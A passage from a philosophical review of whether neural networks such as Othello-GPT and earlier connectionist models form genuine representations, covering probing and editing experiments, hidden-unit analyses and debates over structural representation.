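This reply shows that predicting the next item can lead a network to either theory, though the researchers had to choose the constraint that produced Newton's. It also shows a limit of the earlier test, since a network that fits ellipses has a coherent model of an orbit but would fail a test for forces. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test for a world model the experimenter specifies in advance.

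Vafa and colleagues applied a similar method to Othello. They assigned random labels to boards, trained networks further on a few labelled examples, and checked whether the networks gave different boards different labels. Networks were more likely to confuse two boards if both allowed the same legal moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 for these pairs and 0.63 for other pairs, where 1 is perfect. The researchers infer that the networks group positions by legal moves rather than by the full board.

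*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this tendency to the part of the training signal that directly rewards features useful for predicting the next move. It attributes the rest of the board model to indirect effects of training, such as the benefit of preparing information for later predictions.

The evidence that the network does not represent the full board is weaker than it looks. Boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways, and a network that encodes squares one by one should confuse similar boards more often. The study's own results on meaningful tasks also support a full-board representation. The legal moves do not reveal how many discs each colour has, yet a transformer first trained on Othello moves learned to tell which colour had more with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per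 cent for one that started from random weights.

### What incoherence would show

A network's states can each represent something even if they don't form a coherent whole. Suppose a driver in Manhattan has no map, only a set of cards that each describe one junction, and some of the cards conflict. Each card can still guide the driver at its own junction, and can still be wrong about it. Similarly, a taxi network could represent the current intersection without having a map, and an Othello network could represent the square D4 without a unified representation of the board. The chess networks that an adversary could force into illegal moves might also represent individual pieces.

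The local rules are a weak objection to this claim, because they concern how the network computes a square's state, not how it uses that state. An eight-layer network cannot replay a game of up to 60 moves one step at a time, so it has to do much of the work in parallel, and many small checks are a natural way to do that.

A sceptic can reply that the board is only our summary. The experimenter trains a probe for each square, arranges the 64 outputs in a grid and calls the result the network's board. The network itself may contain only many units whose combined effect usually resembles what a board would produce, in which case "the model uses a board" is a convenient but approximate description.

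This reply is somewhat convincing for the board as a whole, but less so for single squares, because the editing experiments show that several predicted moves depend on the same encoded disc. The units in a transformer also add their contributions to a shared list of numbers, and later layers receive only the total. So when some units push D4 towards "mine" and others towards "yours", the network itself combines their contributions before anyone applies a probe.

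One can therefore argue for premise (3), that the decoded state functions as a representation, one square at a time, without first showing that the network has a coherent model of Othello. The claim that the network has a map of the board, or a grasp of the game, requires the stronger evidence. The synthetic network's results on the compression and distinction tests provide some of that evidence, but the taxi networks show that an accurate probe does not provide it.

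### World models and understanding

Some researchers treat a world model as a sign of understanding, as the AI researcher Andrew Ng did with Othello-GPT in 2023. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) replies that the experiments show that the network acquired a board state with a role in prediction, but that calling this state a world model does not justify attributing any wider understanding. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) instead presents Othello-GPT as having learned a hidden model of both the board and the rules. The evidence that it learned the rules is less direct, since the probes read only the board.

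Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that even a perfect world model would fall short of human understanding. They borrow Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer built from dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Given the number 641, one particular domino never falls. A model that tracked every domino would predict this, but could explain it only by the fact that no neighbouring domino falls either. The better explanation is that 641 is prime. One could add primality to the model as a further state, but Gupta and Pruthi object that a framework that can include whatever is missing as another state no longer explains much.

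They make a similar point about mathematics. Someone can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order, and a model that only tracks which step follows from which would be in the same position.

This argument limits what we should conclude about Othello-GPT's understanding of the game, but it does little to support anti-representationalism. Anti-representationalists deny representation and content, and a state can represent a disc on D4 even in a system that understands nothing about Othello.

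## Hidden-unit analyses of neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s

The argument that trained networks form representations is older than transformers. In the late 1980s, connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple units, trained small networks and examined their hidden units, which lie between input and output. Nobody specifies what hidden units should respond to, but some of them encoded features that the researchers had not supplied. Philosophers spent the next decade arguing about whether these encodings were representations.

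### Families and phonemes

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and twelve people each. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to activate the output units for everyone who fitted. For example, the correct output for "Colin" and "has aunt" was both of Colin's aunts. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about which people were alike.

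The input units for people fed into only six hidden units, and Hinton worked out what these encoded by inspecting their weights. One mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the six units ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same code as the Italian in the same position in the family tree. None encoded a person's sex, probably because every relationship word in the task already determined the sex of the answer.

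The two trees contain 104 facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and tested it on the other four, then repeated the procedure from new random weights. It got seven of the eight test cases right. Simple correlations between people and answers would have misled it, because each test person had appeared in training only with other answers. Hinton concluded that the network had extracted the structure we attribute to the families, though eight test cases are very few.

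Hinton also wanted to avoid "awkward questions about whether the network really understands" a feature such as being old. He suggested describing a unit by the set of people for whom it is active, and calling a set of units good if the way they divide people up helps to express the regularities of the domain. This describes what a unit does without settling what it represents.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg described NETtalk in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987). The network received seven letters at a time and gave the sound of the middle one. A version with 120 hidden units learned to give 98 per cent of the sounds correctly for 1,000 common words. Without further training, it got 77 per cent right on a dictionary of 20,012 words. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also made an early argument that the network was not a look-up table. The standard version had 80 hidden units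 and 18,629 weights, and experiments with damaged weights suggested that about four bits were enough to specify each one. The network therefore held about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary took up nearly 2 million.

To see how the standard version worked, Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged its hidden activations for each of 79 letter-sound pairings. They then applied hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the most similar items or groups until they form a single tree. The tree divided mainly into vowels and consonants. Below that, the vowels were grouped mostly by letter and the consonants more by sound. Three networks that started from different random weights ended up with completely different weights but nearly the same tree. Sejnowski and Rosenberg inferred that researchers studying either brains or networks should look for stable patterns across groups of units rather than in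 single units or connections.

NETtalk's output units described sounds by 21 articulatory features, including the height of a vowel and whether a consonant is a stop. The training signal therefore already treated vowels and consonants differently, so the network's division between them is weak evidence that it discovered the distinction itself. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* reports that the network also seemed to arrange vowels by height and place of articulation without the use of articulatory features, which is better evidence that some of the structure came from learning the task.

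### Predicting the next word

Neither of these networks predicted a sequence. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, used one that did, the simple recurrent network. It takes in one item at a time and keeps a copy of its hidden activations for the next step:

h_t = f(W x_t + U h_{t−1})

Here x_t is the current item, h_t is the list of hidden activations, W and U are weights, and f is a fixed function. The network predicts the next item from h_t. Everything it retains about earlier items must pass through h_{t−1}, whereas a transformer can use attention to access any earlier item.

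Elman trained such a network on 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", that a program generated from 29 words. Each word again had its own input unit, and nothing marked it as a noun or a verb. The next word was rarely certain, so Elman compared the network's outputs with the frequencies of the possible next words. The average cosine between the two lists was 0.916, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

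Elman then averaged the hidden activations for each word across all its contexts and clustered the averages into a tree. The tree separated verbs from nouns, and divided the nouns into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns split further into humans and animals, and the inanimate ones included groups for food and for breakable things. Elman concluded that the network had learned these classes from word order. He also replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the network without further training. "Zog" took the position in the tree that "man" had occupied.

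But Elman reported a serious problem with averaging that Tony Plate had pointed out to him. Hidden activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and nouns of one class tend to follow the same words, so the average activations for those nouns could be similar even if the network had learned nothing. The result for "zog" doesn't rule this out, because the network had no training on that word and could only have placed it by its contexts. Elman recommended clustering individual occurrences of words instead. Probing an untrained network guards against the same kind of mistake.

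Elman did not think the network knew what its classes referred to. It had no information that could connect "dragon" with anything outside the sentences, and Elman repeated James McClelland's joke that the task was like learning a language by listening to the radio. He suggested that a more realistic model would also receive information about an environment, and that word meanings would come from associations between the sentences and that environment.

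Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, moved on to sentences with relative clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". To predict "feed" rather than "feeds", a network has to keep track of the plural subject while it processes a clause with its own singular subject and verb. The network learned to do this, but only when Elman started it on simple sentences and gradually added complex ones.

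Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, to look for how the network represented whether a subject was singular or plural. He compared two sentences that were not in its training data, "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". Their activations differed along the second of these directions from the first word through the relative clause. The difference disappeared after the main verb, when it was no longer needed for prediction. Other directions distinguished subjects from objects and main clauses from embedded ones, although the representation of embedding degraded after about three levels.

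Elman took success at the task as prima facie evidence of abstract internal representations, and pointed out that people draw the same inference about human speakers from behaviour alone. His analysis provides further evidence, because the difference in hidden-unit activity lasts exactly as long as the grammar requires. However, it does not show that the network used this particular direction to choose the verb.

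### Recovering the states of a grammar

The closest ancestor of Othello-GPT is a network in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland, 1989) that was trained on strings of letters from a finite-state grammar. The grammar consists of a few numbered states joined by lettered arrows, and following the arrows from the start to the end spells out a legal string. Each of the five letters appears on two arrows, so the current state can't be identified from a letter alone. For example, in the string TXX, the first X can be followed by X or S, but the second can be followed only by T or V.

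The current state must therefore be inferred from the string, much as a board position must be inferred from a transcript. Different strings can also lead to the same state. P and TXX, for example, both lead to the state that allows T or V next. A network that predicts well has to treat these two histories alike, which is also what Vafa and colleagues' compression test requires of Othello-GPT.

With only three hidden units and 60,000 training strings, the network appeared to learn the grammar perfectly. Cleeremans and colleagues tested it on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3 per cent were legal, and it accepted all the legal strings and rejected the rest. It also predicted exactly the right set of next letters at each step of legal strings more than 100 letters long, although no training string had been longer than 30.

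Clustering the hidden activations produced groups that matched the states of the grammar, regardless of the latest letter. The researchers concluded that the network closely approximated the machine that had generated its training data. Within each group, however, the patterns were arranged by the route that had led to the state, which is information that a machine tracking only the current state would have discarded.

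The match also depended on the shortage of hidden units. A network with more hidden units than it needed could do the task equally well without forming clear groups for the states. It tended instead to keep separate codes for different arrows and routes. As Cleeremans and colleagues concluded, correct behaviour therefore does not guarantee that a network's internal states divide up as the grammar does. Othello-GPT is a stronger case in this respect because its layers have far more activation values than the board has squares, so a lack of space is unlikely to explain how it encodes the board.

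Extra information about the route taken through the grammar can help a network predict the next letter. In another experiment, legal strings could have at most eight letters. After TSSXXV, the next letter can be V or P, but after TSSSXXV only V lets the string end within the limit. A network with 15 hidden units learned this difference from 21 of the 43 possible strings. *Graded State Machines* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991) developed this work at greater length, describing networks whose states differ by degrees depending on the letters that came before.

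Their last experiment shows when such a network loses information about earlier input. They designed a grammar in which the first letter determined the last one and the letters in between followed the same rules either way. After training on 2.4 million letters, the network could not predict the final letter. They then made the probabilities of the middle letters depend slightly on the first letter. With this change, the network predicted the right final letter 66.9 per cent of the time and the wrong one 11.3 per cent, and gave the two about equal weight in the remaining cases. Its accuracy fell to chance when there were seven letters in between. Recurrent networks of this kind easily retain information about earlier input when it helps with every prediction along the way, and tend to lose it when it matters only later.

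### Content as position in activation space

The philosopher Paul Churchland built a theory of content on results like these. In a network with 80 hidden units, each pattern of activation across those units is a point in an 80-dimensional space. Churchland proposed that a pattern's content depends on where it lies in this space relative to other patterns. On his view, concepts are regions of the space, and regions that are closer together have more similar contents. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) point out in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that this would explain why people broadly agree about which things are similar, and why they recognise a word faster after a related one.

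Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised an objection in 1992 that Laakso and Cottrell quote at length. Two points have similar positions only if they lie in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions. But networks may have different numbers of hidden units, and different brains have different neurons. Churchland would therefore need to say when a dimension of one space means the same as a dimension of another, which brings back the question of when two things have the same meaning that the theory was supposed to avoid.

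Laakso and Cottrell replied that we need to compare only the distances between points. Take the hidden activations of network X for a set of m inputs and calculate the distance between every pair:

d_X(i, j) = ‖x_i − x_j‖

This gives m(m − 1)/2 distances. One then computes the distances for network Y on the same inputs and correlates the two lists. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging either space does not change the correlation, and the spaces may have different numbers of dimensions.

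They tried the method on networks that sorted 627 measurements of coloured samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the measurements in four encodings, as if to four species with different eyes, and trained five networks on each. Correlations between networks trained on the same encoding were always above 0.87, and correlations between networks trained on three of the different encodings were above 0.8. Two of those three encodings were almost perfectly correlated before any training, so their agreement is unsurprising. The third encoding's agreement with them is more informative because its initial correlation with them was only about 0.6. The fourth encoding was little more than a serial number and almost uncorrelated with the rest, and networks trained on it matched the others somewhat less well. Networks with different numbers of hidden units also reached similar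 arrangements.

However, all of these networks had learned to produce the same five labels, which alone would push their hidden activations into five similar groups. A better test of shared content would compare networks that had learned different tasks involving the same colours.

Fodor and Lepore's more basic complaint, in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), was that the dimensions in Churchland's theory should be features that concepts have, such as the width of a nose in a space of faces, whereas Laakso and Cottrell compared spaces whose dimensions are the activity of units. Even a perfect way to match states across brains or networks would leave open whether matching states have the same content. In one of their examples, two people both have a concept of Nebraska, but only one has heard of Guadalajara and has a view about how far it is from Nebraska. Comparing their neurons does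 not settle how much this difference matters to what each means by "Nebraska".

They also asked what gives the dimensions their content. If the redness dimension is about redness because red things cause activity along it, a state could be about dogs because dogs cause it, and its position in a space would be unnecessary. This point is hard for Laakso and Cottrell's method to avoid, because it matches points across two networks by labelling each with the input that caused it. The distances between points can show that the networks arrange their states alike, but connecting that arrangement with colours requires knowing what caused the states.

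Fodor and Lepore doubted that similarity of meaning could replace sameness of meaning. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false of a comatose Nixon. If a thought's content is supposed to determine when the thought is true, having similar content is not enough. Churchland might reply, as Fodor and Lepore expected, that this objection relies on a kind of semantics he meant to replace. But premise (4) concerns states that can be correct or incorrect, and on that question Fodor and Lepore have the stronger argument.

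Laakso and Cottrell's method has long been used to compare structure. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) addressed a closely related problem in neuroscience, where researchers cannot match a model's units one by one with brain recordings. Townsend (2023) tested several structural accounts of representation, including Churchland's, by extending the fuller version of the method that Laakso and Cottrell published in 2000. A high correlation between two systems means that they arrange the same inputs similarly, but they may be responding to different features that happen to occur together.

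### Separate beliefs and explanatory work

Other philosophers questioned whether the networks contained anything like the beliefs that people ascribe to one another. A woman may go to her office to read her e-mail even though she also wants to talk to her assistant and believes he is there. People ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which belief led her to go. In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that there are no such facts about some connectionist networks. They trained a small network with four hidden units to judge whether 16 sentences such as "Dogs have fur" were true. The same weights stored all of the answers, so it made no sense to ask which stored sentence had produced a given judgement. They concluded that if human memory is like this, there are no beliefs as ordinarily understood.

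Their conclusion is conditional and concerns beliefs rather than representations in general. Andy Clark replied that cluster analysis can reveal distinct states that are invisible in a list of weights. His reply works better for temporary activations than for lasting beliefs, because a cluster in NETtalk's activations shows how the network is treating the current letter but does not isolate the part of the weights that stores a particular pronunciation.

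By 1997 Ramsey was arguing more directly against representations in these networks. He held that the standard reasons for treating hidden units and weights as representations do not establish a notion of representation that explains anything, and that connectionist explanations would lose nothing without it. In the letter-string network, for example, one can describe how each letter and hidden pattern produce the next hidden pattern, and how that produces a prediction, without saying that any pattern stands for anything.

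Ramsey can accept that the grammar's states explain why P and TXX lead to the same predictions, which a list of patterns does not. A turnstile's locked and unlocked states explain its behaviour without representing anything, and the network might likewise have states that work as the grammar's states do without representing the grammar. Showing that it represents the grammar would take a further argument. Ramsey later expanded this demand into his job description challenge.

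### The dynamical alternative

Van Gelder used the steam governor as an example in a 1995 paper. Another of his examples was decision field theory, in which a person's preference between options drifts over time until it is strong enough to produce a choice.

Elman's work fits the dynamical approach well. He called the recurrent network a simple dynamical system and suggested that its grammatical knowledge lies in how words move it from state to state. He also called those states representations. The two descriptions are compatible, and van Gelder himself allowed that dynamical systems might contain unfamiliar kinds of representation, including whole paths through a space of states. Calling a network dynamical therefore does not show that it lacks representations.

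Clark and Josefa Toribio reviewed the new anti-representationalism in 1994 and thought that it claimed more than its evidence supported. Its best examples, such as Brooks's robots, dealt with things that were present and could guide action directly. They argued that other problems are "representation-hungry". Some require a system to deal with what is absent, imaginary or merely possible, while others require it to treat many physically dissimilar inputs as alike. Predicting Othello moves from a transcript requires both, so success there supports Clark and Toribio's distinction between the two classes of problem without undermining the evidence from the robots.

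### What interventions add to the old dispute

Early researchers already had methods similar to most of those now used to interpret networks. In *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, Bullinaria (1994) used discriminant analysis to look for weighted sums that separate groups labelled in advance, much as a linear probe does. But early researchers mostly lacked a way to test whether the network used the structure they found. Sejnowski and Rosenberg did add random numbers to NETtalk's weights, and small changes did little harm. This showed that the network was robust, but random damage cannot show what any particular state does.

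Recurrent networks partly make up for this, since everything they retain about the past has to pass through the hidden layer. The hidden pattern as a whole must therefore affect the predictions. But the pattern carries several kinds of information, and clustering does not show which of them the network uses to predict. Elman did not test whether moving the activations from "singular" to "plural" along his second direction would make the network predict "chase" instead of "chases". The edits to Othello-GPT are tests of this kind.

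Such edits answer part of Ramsey, Stich and Garon's challenge by showing that the code for each disc has a fairly distinct causal role. This evidence concerns the current board position, which the activations encode. It does not show that the weights store the rules of Othello, or facts such as where Paris is, as separate items.

Interventions also help with Fodor and Lepore's question about how to choose dimensions. The edits to Othello-GPT support using "mine" and "yours" rather than "black" and "white", so the choice is no longer just a matter of the experimenter's taste. But successfully changing the moves does not explain why activity along the right dimension is about discs, and the experimenter still has to explain that.

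Intervention experiments barely weaken Ramsey's 1997 argument. They are a very good way to test whether hidden units cause a network's outputs, but Ramsey never denied that they do.

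## Structural representation and the job of a representation, tested on board states

According to premise (3), a state that a network uses the way Othello-GPT uses its encoded board does the job of a representation. Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) explains why this needs an argument. Any machine contains many states between its inputs and outputs, and most of them represent nothing. Someone who calls one of them a representation has to meet the job description challenge by explaining what the state contributes by representing something, beyond what it contributes as a cause.

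Detectors do not easily meet it. Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* gives the example of a nocturnal cricket whose hearing organs respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose the ultrasound makes a certain cell fire, and the firing makes the cricket flee. This is already a complete causal explanation of the escape, and Ramsey thinks that adding that the cell represents a bat explains nothing more.

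A map, by contrast, gets a driver across Toronto because its lines are arranged as the streets are, including streets the driver has not reached yet. An account that mentioned only ink, eyes and steering would leave out why the trip succeeded. *Metaphor and Truth*, Tonneau's (2011) review of Ramsey's book, reports the book's conclusion that only the structured representations of the computational theory of mind stay true to representationalism. Other uses of "representation" come closer to receptors or causal mediation.

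Philosophers call a map-like state a structural representation. Othello-GPT's encoded board qualifies only if it resembles a map rather than 64 separate detectors, one for each square.

### What a map-like state needs

Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the dots on an underground map, and let f take each dot to a station. V is a relation between dots, such as being joined by a line, and H is a relation between stations, such as being one stop apart. The map has a structural correspondence to the network of stations if, for every pair of dots,

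V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

Correspondences like this are too easy to find. In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley pairs temperatures with heights in a jumbled order, so that 0 °C goes with 12 cm, 1 °C with 44 cm and 2 °C with 5 cm. If one defines a relation that puts 12 cm before 44 cm and 44 cm before 5 cm, the pairing preserves the order of the temperatures. Similarly, one could assign the squares of an Othello board to any 64 units of an untrained network and call two units "neighbours" whenever their squares are neighbours. The untrained network would then correspond perfectly to the board.

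A correspondence therefore matters only if the system exploits it, meaning that the system's success depends on it. Artiga shows that philosophers could mean at least five things by "exploit", each stricter than the one before. The weakest reading requires only that the system use its individual states and that the correspondence help explain why each state occurs at the right time. Even the cricket's cell qualifies, because we can pair the ratio between its two firing rates with a relation between ordinary noise and ultrasound.

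A stricter reading requires the system to use relations among its states as a guide to relations in the world, as a traveller uses the distances between dots on a map. Under the test Artiga adopts, a system meets this requirement if it does worse when the match between the relations is weakened but each state's own link to the world stays intact. If the cricket's cell fired 100 times faster for ultrasound instead of 50 times faster, the cricket would escape just as well, so the cell fails the test. The primary visual cortex may fail too. Neighbouring cells there respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, but this may be only because short connections save energy. If so, moving the cells without changing their connections would do no harm.

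Bees pass the test. A bee that associates yellow with nectar forages well because this internal association matches a stable connection between the colour and the food. If a child paints the flowers pink, the bees learn to associate pink with nectar, and that association stops working when the paint disappears.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea also requires that some component respond to the relation itself. On one hypothesis about perception, for example, neurons for "yellow" and "round" fire in synchrony when a single object has both properties, and other neurons respond to that synchrony.

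The two strictest readings add the requirements of varied mathematical operations and offline use. Some insects seem to find food by comparing a remembered view of a landmark with the current view, which requires operations such as subtraction and averaging. Offline use means the system can run the process without current input from the thing represented. The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, where certain cells fire when the rat is in particular places. Before a run, the same cells may fire in the order of the route ahead, which could help the rat plan.

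### One map or 64 detectors

Shea's *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure* distinguishes three kinds of code that help to classify Othello-GPT's representations. Paul Revere's lantern signal, one if the British came by land and two if by sea, was *nominal* because the number of lanterns did not resemble the route. A honeybee's dance is *merely organised*. More waggles mean more distant nectar, so similar dances indicate similar distances, but bees do not compare dances, and the relation between two dances has no content. In a *structural* representation, such as a map, the relations among the parts also have content.

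The code for a single square in Othello-GPT is probably nominal. A square holds my disc, your disc or no disc, and an activation halfway between "mine" and "yours" would not represent any possible state of the square. The code for the whole board has more structure because it is made of parts. Two boards that differ by one disc should have similar codes, much as "Layla runs" and "Layla sleeps" are similar because they share a word. But a paper form with 64 boxes would also have this property, and a correctly completed form need not show that D4 is next to E4.

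The code would be a map only if relations among its parts mirrored relations on the board. One candidate is the angle between the directions for different squares, which might be smaller for neighbours. When Baldwin edited A1, the disc on the diagonally adjacent square B2 also flipped, because the directions for the two squares overlapped. One pair of squares is weak evidence, though, and the overlap only caused an unwanted change. Lee and colleagues used probes based on tensor products and report more general structure shared among the directions. In a code of that type, the direction for "D4 is mine" combines a vector for D4 with a vector for "mine", so the vectors for squares could in principle be arranged like the squares on the board.

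Even a perfect arrangement would not show that the network uses it. Let h be the activations and w the weights with which some unit reads them, so that the unit receives w · h. Now transform the activations with any invertible matrix A and adjust the unit's weights to compensate:

((A⁻¹)ᵀw) · (Ah) = w · h

The unit receives the same input as before. If we also adjust every other component that writes or reads activations to match, the network's predictions stay the same, leaving aside a step in which transformers rescale each list. Yet A may have moved the directions for neighbouring squares far apart. Like the positions of cells in the visual cortex, the angles between these directions may therefore reveal something about how the network learned, but by themselves they do not show what it exploits.

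The way the network reads the codes is more promising. A4 is a legal move if, for example, B4 and C4 hold the opponent's discs and D4 holds one of the player's own. Othello-GPT has units that respond to patterns like this, each of which reads the codes for several squares in a line. So a relation among the codes (being read by the same unit) mirrors a relation among the squares (lying in the same line). The network's success depends on this match, since a unit that read the codes for B4 and H7 together would favour illegal moves. Othello-GPT therefore seems to pass the same test as the bees.

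Shea's condition is harder to meet. On his account, when one place cell in a rat activates another, this indicates that the two places are close, and the rat can choose a short route by choosing a short chain of firing. The units in Othello-GPT do nothing comparable. The fact that B4, C4 and D4 lie on a line is built into the weights, and no activation indicates it. The unit responds to the discs on those squares. On this evidence, the geometry of the board is part of the mechanism that reads the board state, and the state itself is more like the form with 64 boxes. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* considers a looser definition from the psychologist C. R. Gallistel, on which the mirrored relation need not carry content. The encoded board could be structural in that sense.

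Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, agrees with Shea that structural representation requires an operation that exploits relations between vehicles. His example is attention, which compares lists of activations by taking their dot product, multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. Mallory argues that recurrent networks have no such operation. In Othello-GPT, however, each list belongs to a move and contains the codes for all 64 squares, so attention compares one move's list with another's and is not set up to compare D4's code with E4's.

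Some of these comparisons do exploit a relation. In the attention operations that collect one player's moves, a strong match between two lists mirrors the fact that the same player made both moves, and the network can use the match to work out whose discs are whose. By Mallory's standard this may be the clearest structural representation in Othello-GPT, but it concerns turns rather than the layout of the board. Attention that matched moves by their squares would be closer to a map. The chess network Leela is better suited to this because its attention compares squares directly, but it receives the board as input.

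Another test for a map is whether what the network learns about one part of the board extends to the rest. Shea points out that a bee's dance for nectar 400 metres away would work even if no bee had ever found nectar at that distance, because one mechanism handles all distances. Separate detectors for each distance would not extend to a new one. An experimenter could train a network on games in which nobody traps discs along a certain diagonal, then give it a game in which someone does. If it flipped the right discs, it would be applying general knowledge of the board's geometry. The many units with rules for particular squares suggest that it might fail. Li and colleagues' test, which removed one opening move, does not answer this question, because the remaining games would still have contained traps along every line.

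A colour experiment described by Yetman comes closer to showing that a network uses relations. In 2022 Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, all from a limited part of the spectrum. They then asked it to name colours from a different part. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time. When they rotated the colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations among the colours stayed the same, the model scored 36 per cent. When they shuffled the names at random, which destroyed the relations, it scored 13 per cent. Preserving the relations mattered much more than preserving the individual pairings. But Patel and Pavlick examined only the model's answers, so the experiment does not show which internal states the model relied on, and the codes in the prompt already contained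 much of the structure.

The table applies Artiga's five conditions to Othello-GPT's encoded board.

| What the system must do | Mechanism that does it | Encoded board in Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Use individual states that correspond to things | a cricket's ultrasound cell | does this |
| Use relations among the states | a bee's learned association | probably does this, through units that read squares in a line |
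| Contain a component that responds to those relations | neurons that respond to synchrony | not shown for squares, though attention relates moves |
| Perform varied operations on the states | an insect's comparison of two views | not shown for relations among squares |
| Do so offline | place cells in a rat | no evidence |

### Why information cannot settle the format

A more accurate probe would not show whether a network has a map or a set of detectors, because either could carry the same information. Mann (2025), as summarised in Artiga and Martínez's *Editors' introduction* (2025), argues that a set of vehicles can carry more information with its organisation than without it, but that some other set with no organisation could always carry the same amount.

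In Othello, each of the 64 squares has three possible states, so there are 3⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁰, arrangements of the board, including many that play can never reach. A machine could have a separate, unstructured state for every arrangement. These states would carry all the information that 64 detectors, one for each square, would carry, but the machine would have to learn the legal moves for each arrangement from scratch. Mann suggests that the important differences between kinds of code lie in how hard a problem is to solve with them, which is a matter for complexity theory. By this measure, 64 detectors are much better than one state per board, because a unit that reads three squares can ignore the other 61. A map might make the problem easier still if it let the network apply one rule everywhere on the board.

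Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) are more optimistic about structural representation. They argue that cognitive systems exploit the information in structural similarities, and that this justifies calling the similar structures representations. Their main example is representational similarity analysis, which compares distances much as Laakso and Cottrell did. It could show whether Othello-GPT's codes are arranged like the squares on the board but, as the calculation with A shows, establishing that the network exploits this arrangement would take further evidence.

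Maley argues that structural representation is analogue representation, in which a greater magnitude in the representation stands for a greater magnitude in the thing represented. In a thermometer, for example, a taller column means a higher temperature. Photographs and maps preserve order along several dimensions. By this definition, the encoded release and birth dates in language models are better examples than the Othello board, because pushing activations further along one direction produces steadily later years. A disc that is "mine" is not greater in any magnitude than one that is "yours", so the board would count only if the codes for its squares preserved the order of its rows and columns. Mallory, however, denies that an analogue format is enough. He would call the encoded dates structural only if some operation used the relations between them, for example by comparing two dates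 to find which came first.

### Guidance, separation and error

The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski describes the job of a map differently. On his account, a structural representation must guide what the system does, it must be possible to decouple the representation from its target, and the system must be able to detect when the representation is wrong.

The editing experiments show that Othello-GPT meets the requirement of guidance, if producing a prediction counts as doing something.

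It is less clear whether the network's internal board state is decoupled from its target. The network never receives a board, so in one sense the state is always separate from it. But the moves in the input determine the encoded board at every step, much as ultrasound determines the state of the cricket's cell. The edits show that the state can still guide the network's predictions when it no longer matches the moves that usually cause it, although an experimenter has to create that mismatch. Decoupling also does not distinguish maps from detectors very well. Artiga mentions body clocks, which might count as detectors of the time of day but can keep running correctly for some days without any input from the environment.

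The evidence for error detection is the weakest. During training, the network's weights change when it predicts the wrong move, but the training signal doesn't include the board state. After training, the network gets no feedback on whether its predictions were right. When later layers restored the original board after an edit, information from the unedited earlier moves could have outweighed the edit without any part of the network registering a conflict, even though it looked as if the network had detected a mistake. Better evidence would be an internal state that responds to any mismatch between the encoded board and the moves, whichever square is wrong.

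### Information plus use

Othello-GPT meets looser standards much more easily. Yetman sets out three criteria that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform a task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Probes and edits provide evidence that Othello-GPT meets the first two. A plausible case of misrepresentation would be a position late in the game in which the probe reads the wrong colour for a disc and the model predicts moves that suit the board with that wrong colour. Whether this is an error in the activations, or only a mismatch that an observer can point out, depends on what gives them their content, which is the subject of premise (4).

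Yetman rejects two features of Harding's account. Harding ties each representation to a particular task, but Yetman objects that a map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Harding also includes misrepresentation in the account, because errors should explain failures. Yetman replies that for a driver who stays on the highways, a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else works as well as a perfect one.

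The encoded board satisfies all four of Yetman's conditions: information, exploitability, robust behaviour and a role in the mechanism. The behaviour is robust because the network predicts legal moves in games it was not trained on, and even from board positions that legal play cannot reach. Its predictions are less reliable late in the game, but Yetman argues that robustness is always relative to a task and an environment.

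But the cricket's cell also seems to satisfy Yetman's conditions. It carries information about ultrasound, the cricket can use this information, doing so enables a reliable escape, and the cell is part of the mechanism. Yetman can accept this result, since the paper lists feature detectors among its standard examples of representation, but Ramsey cannot, because detectors were the reason for his challenge. Passing Yetman's test shows that Othello-GPT is not a look-up table, but someone who agrees with Ramsey about detectors will want further evidence that it represents the board.

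### Whether maps are only elaborate detectors

Some philosophers doubt Ramsey's contrast between structural representations and receptors. Morgan argued in 2014 that the two notions do not differ when properly spelled out. He thinks they seem distinct only because people confuse structural representations with the mental models that might support memory and imagery. He adds that structural representations occur even in plants, so they cannot be distinctively mental. Nirshberg and Shapiro made a similar case in 2020.

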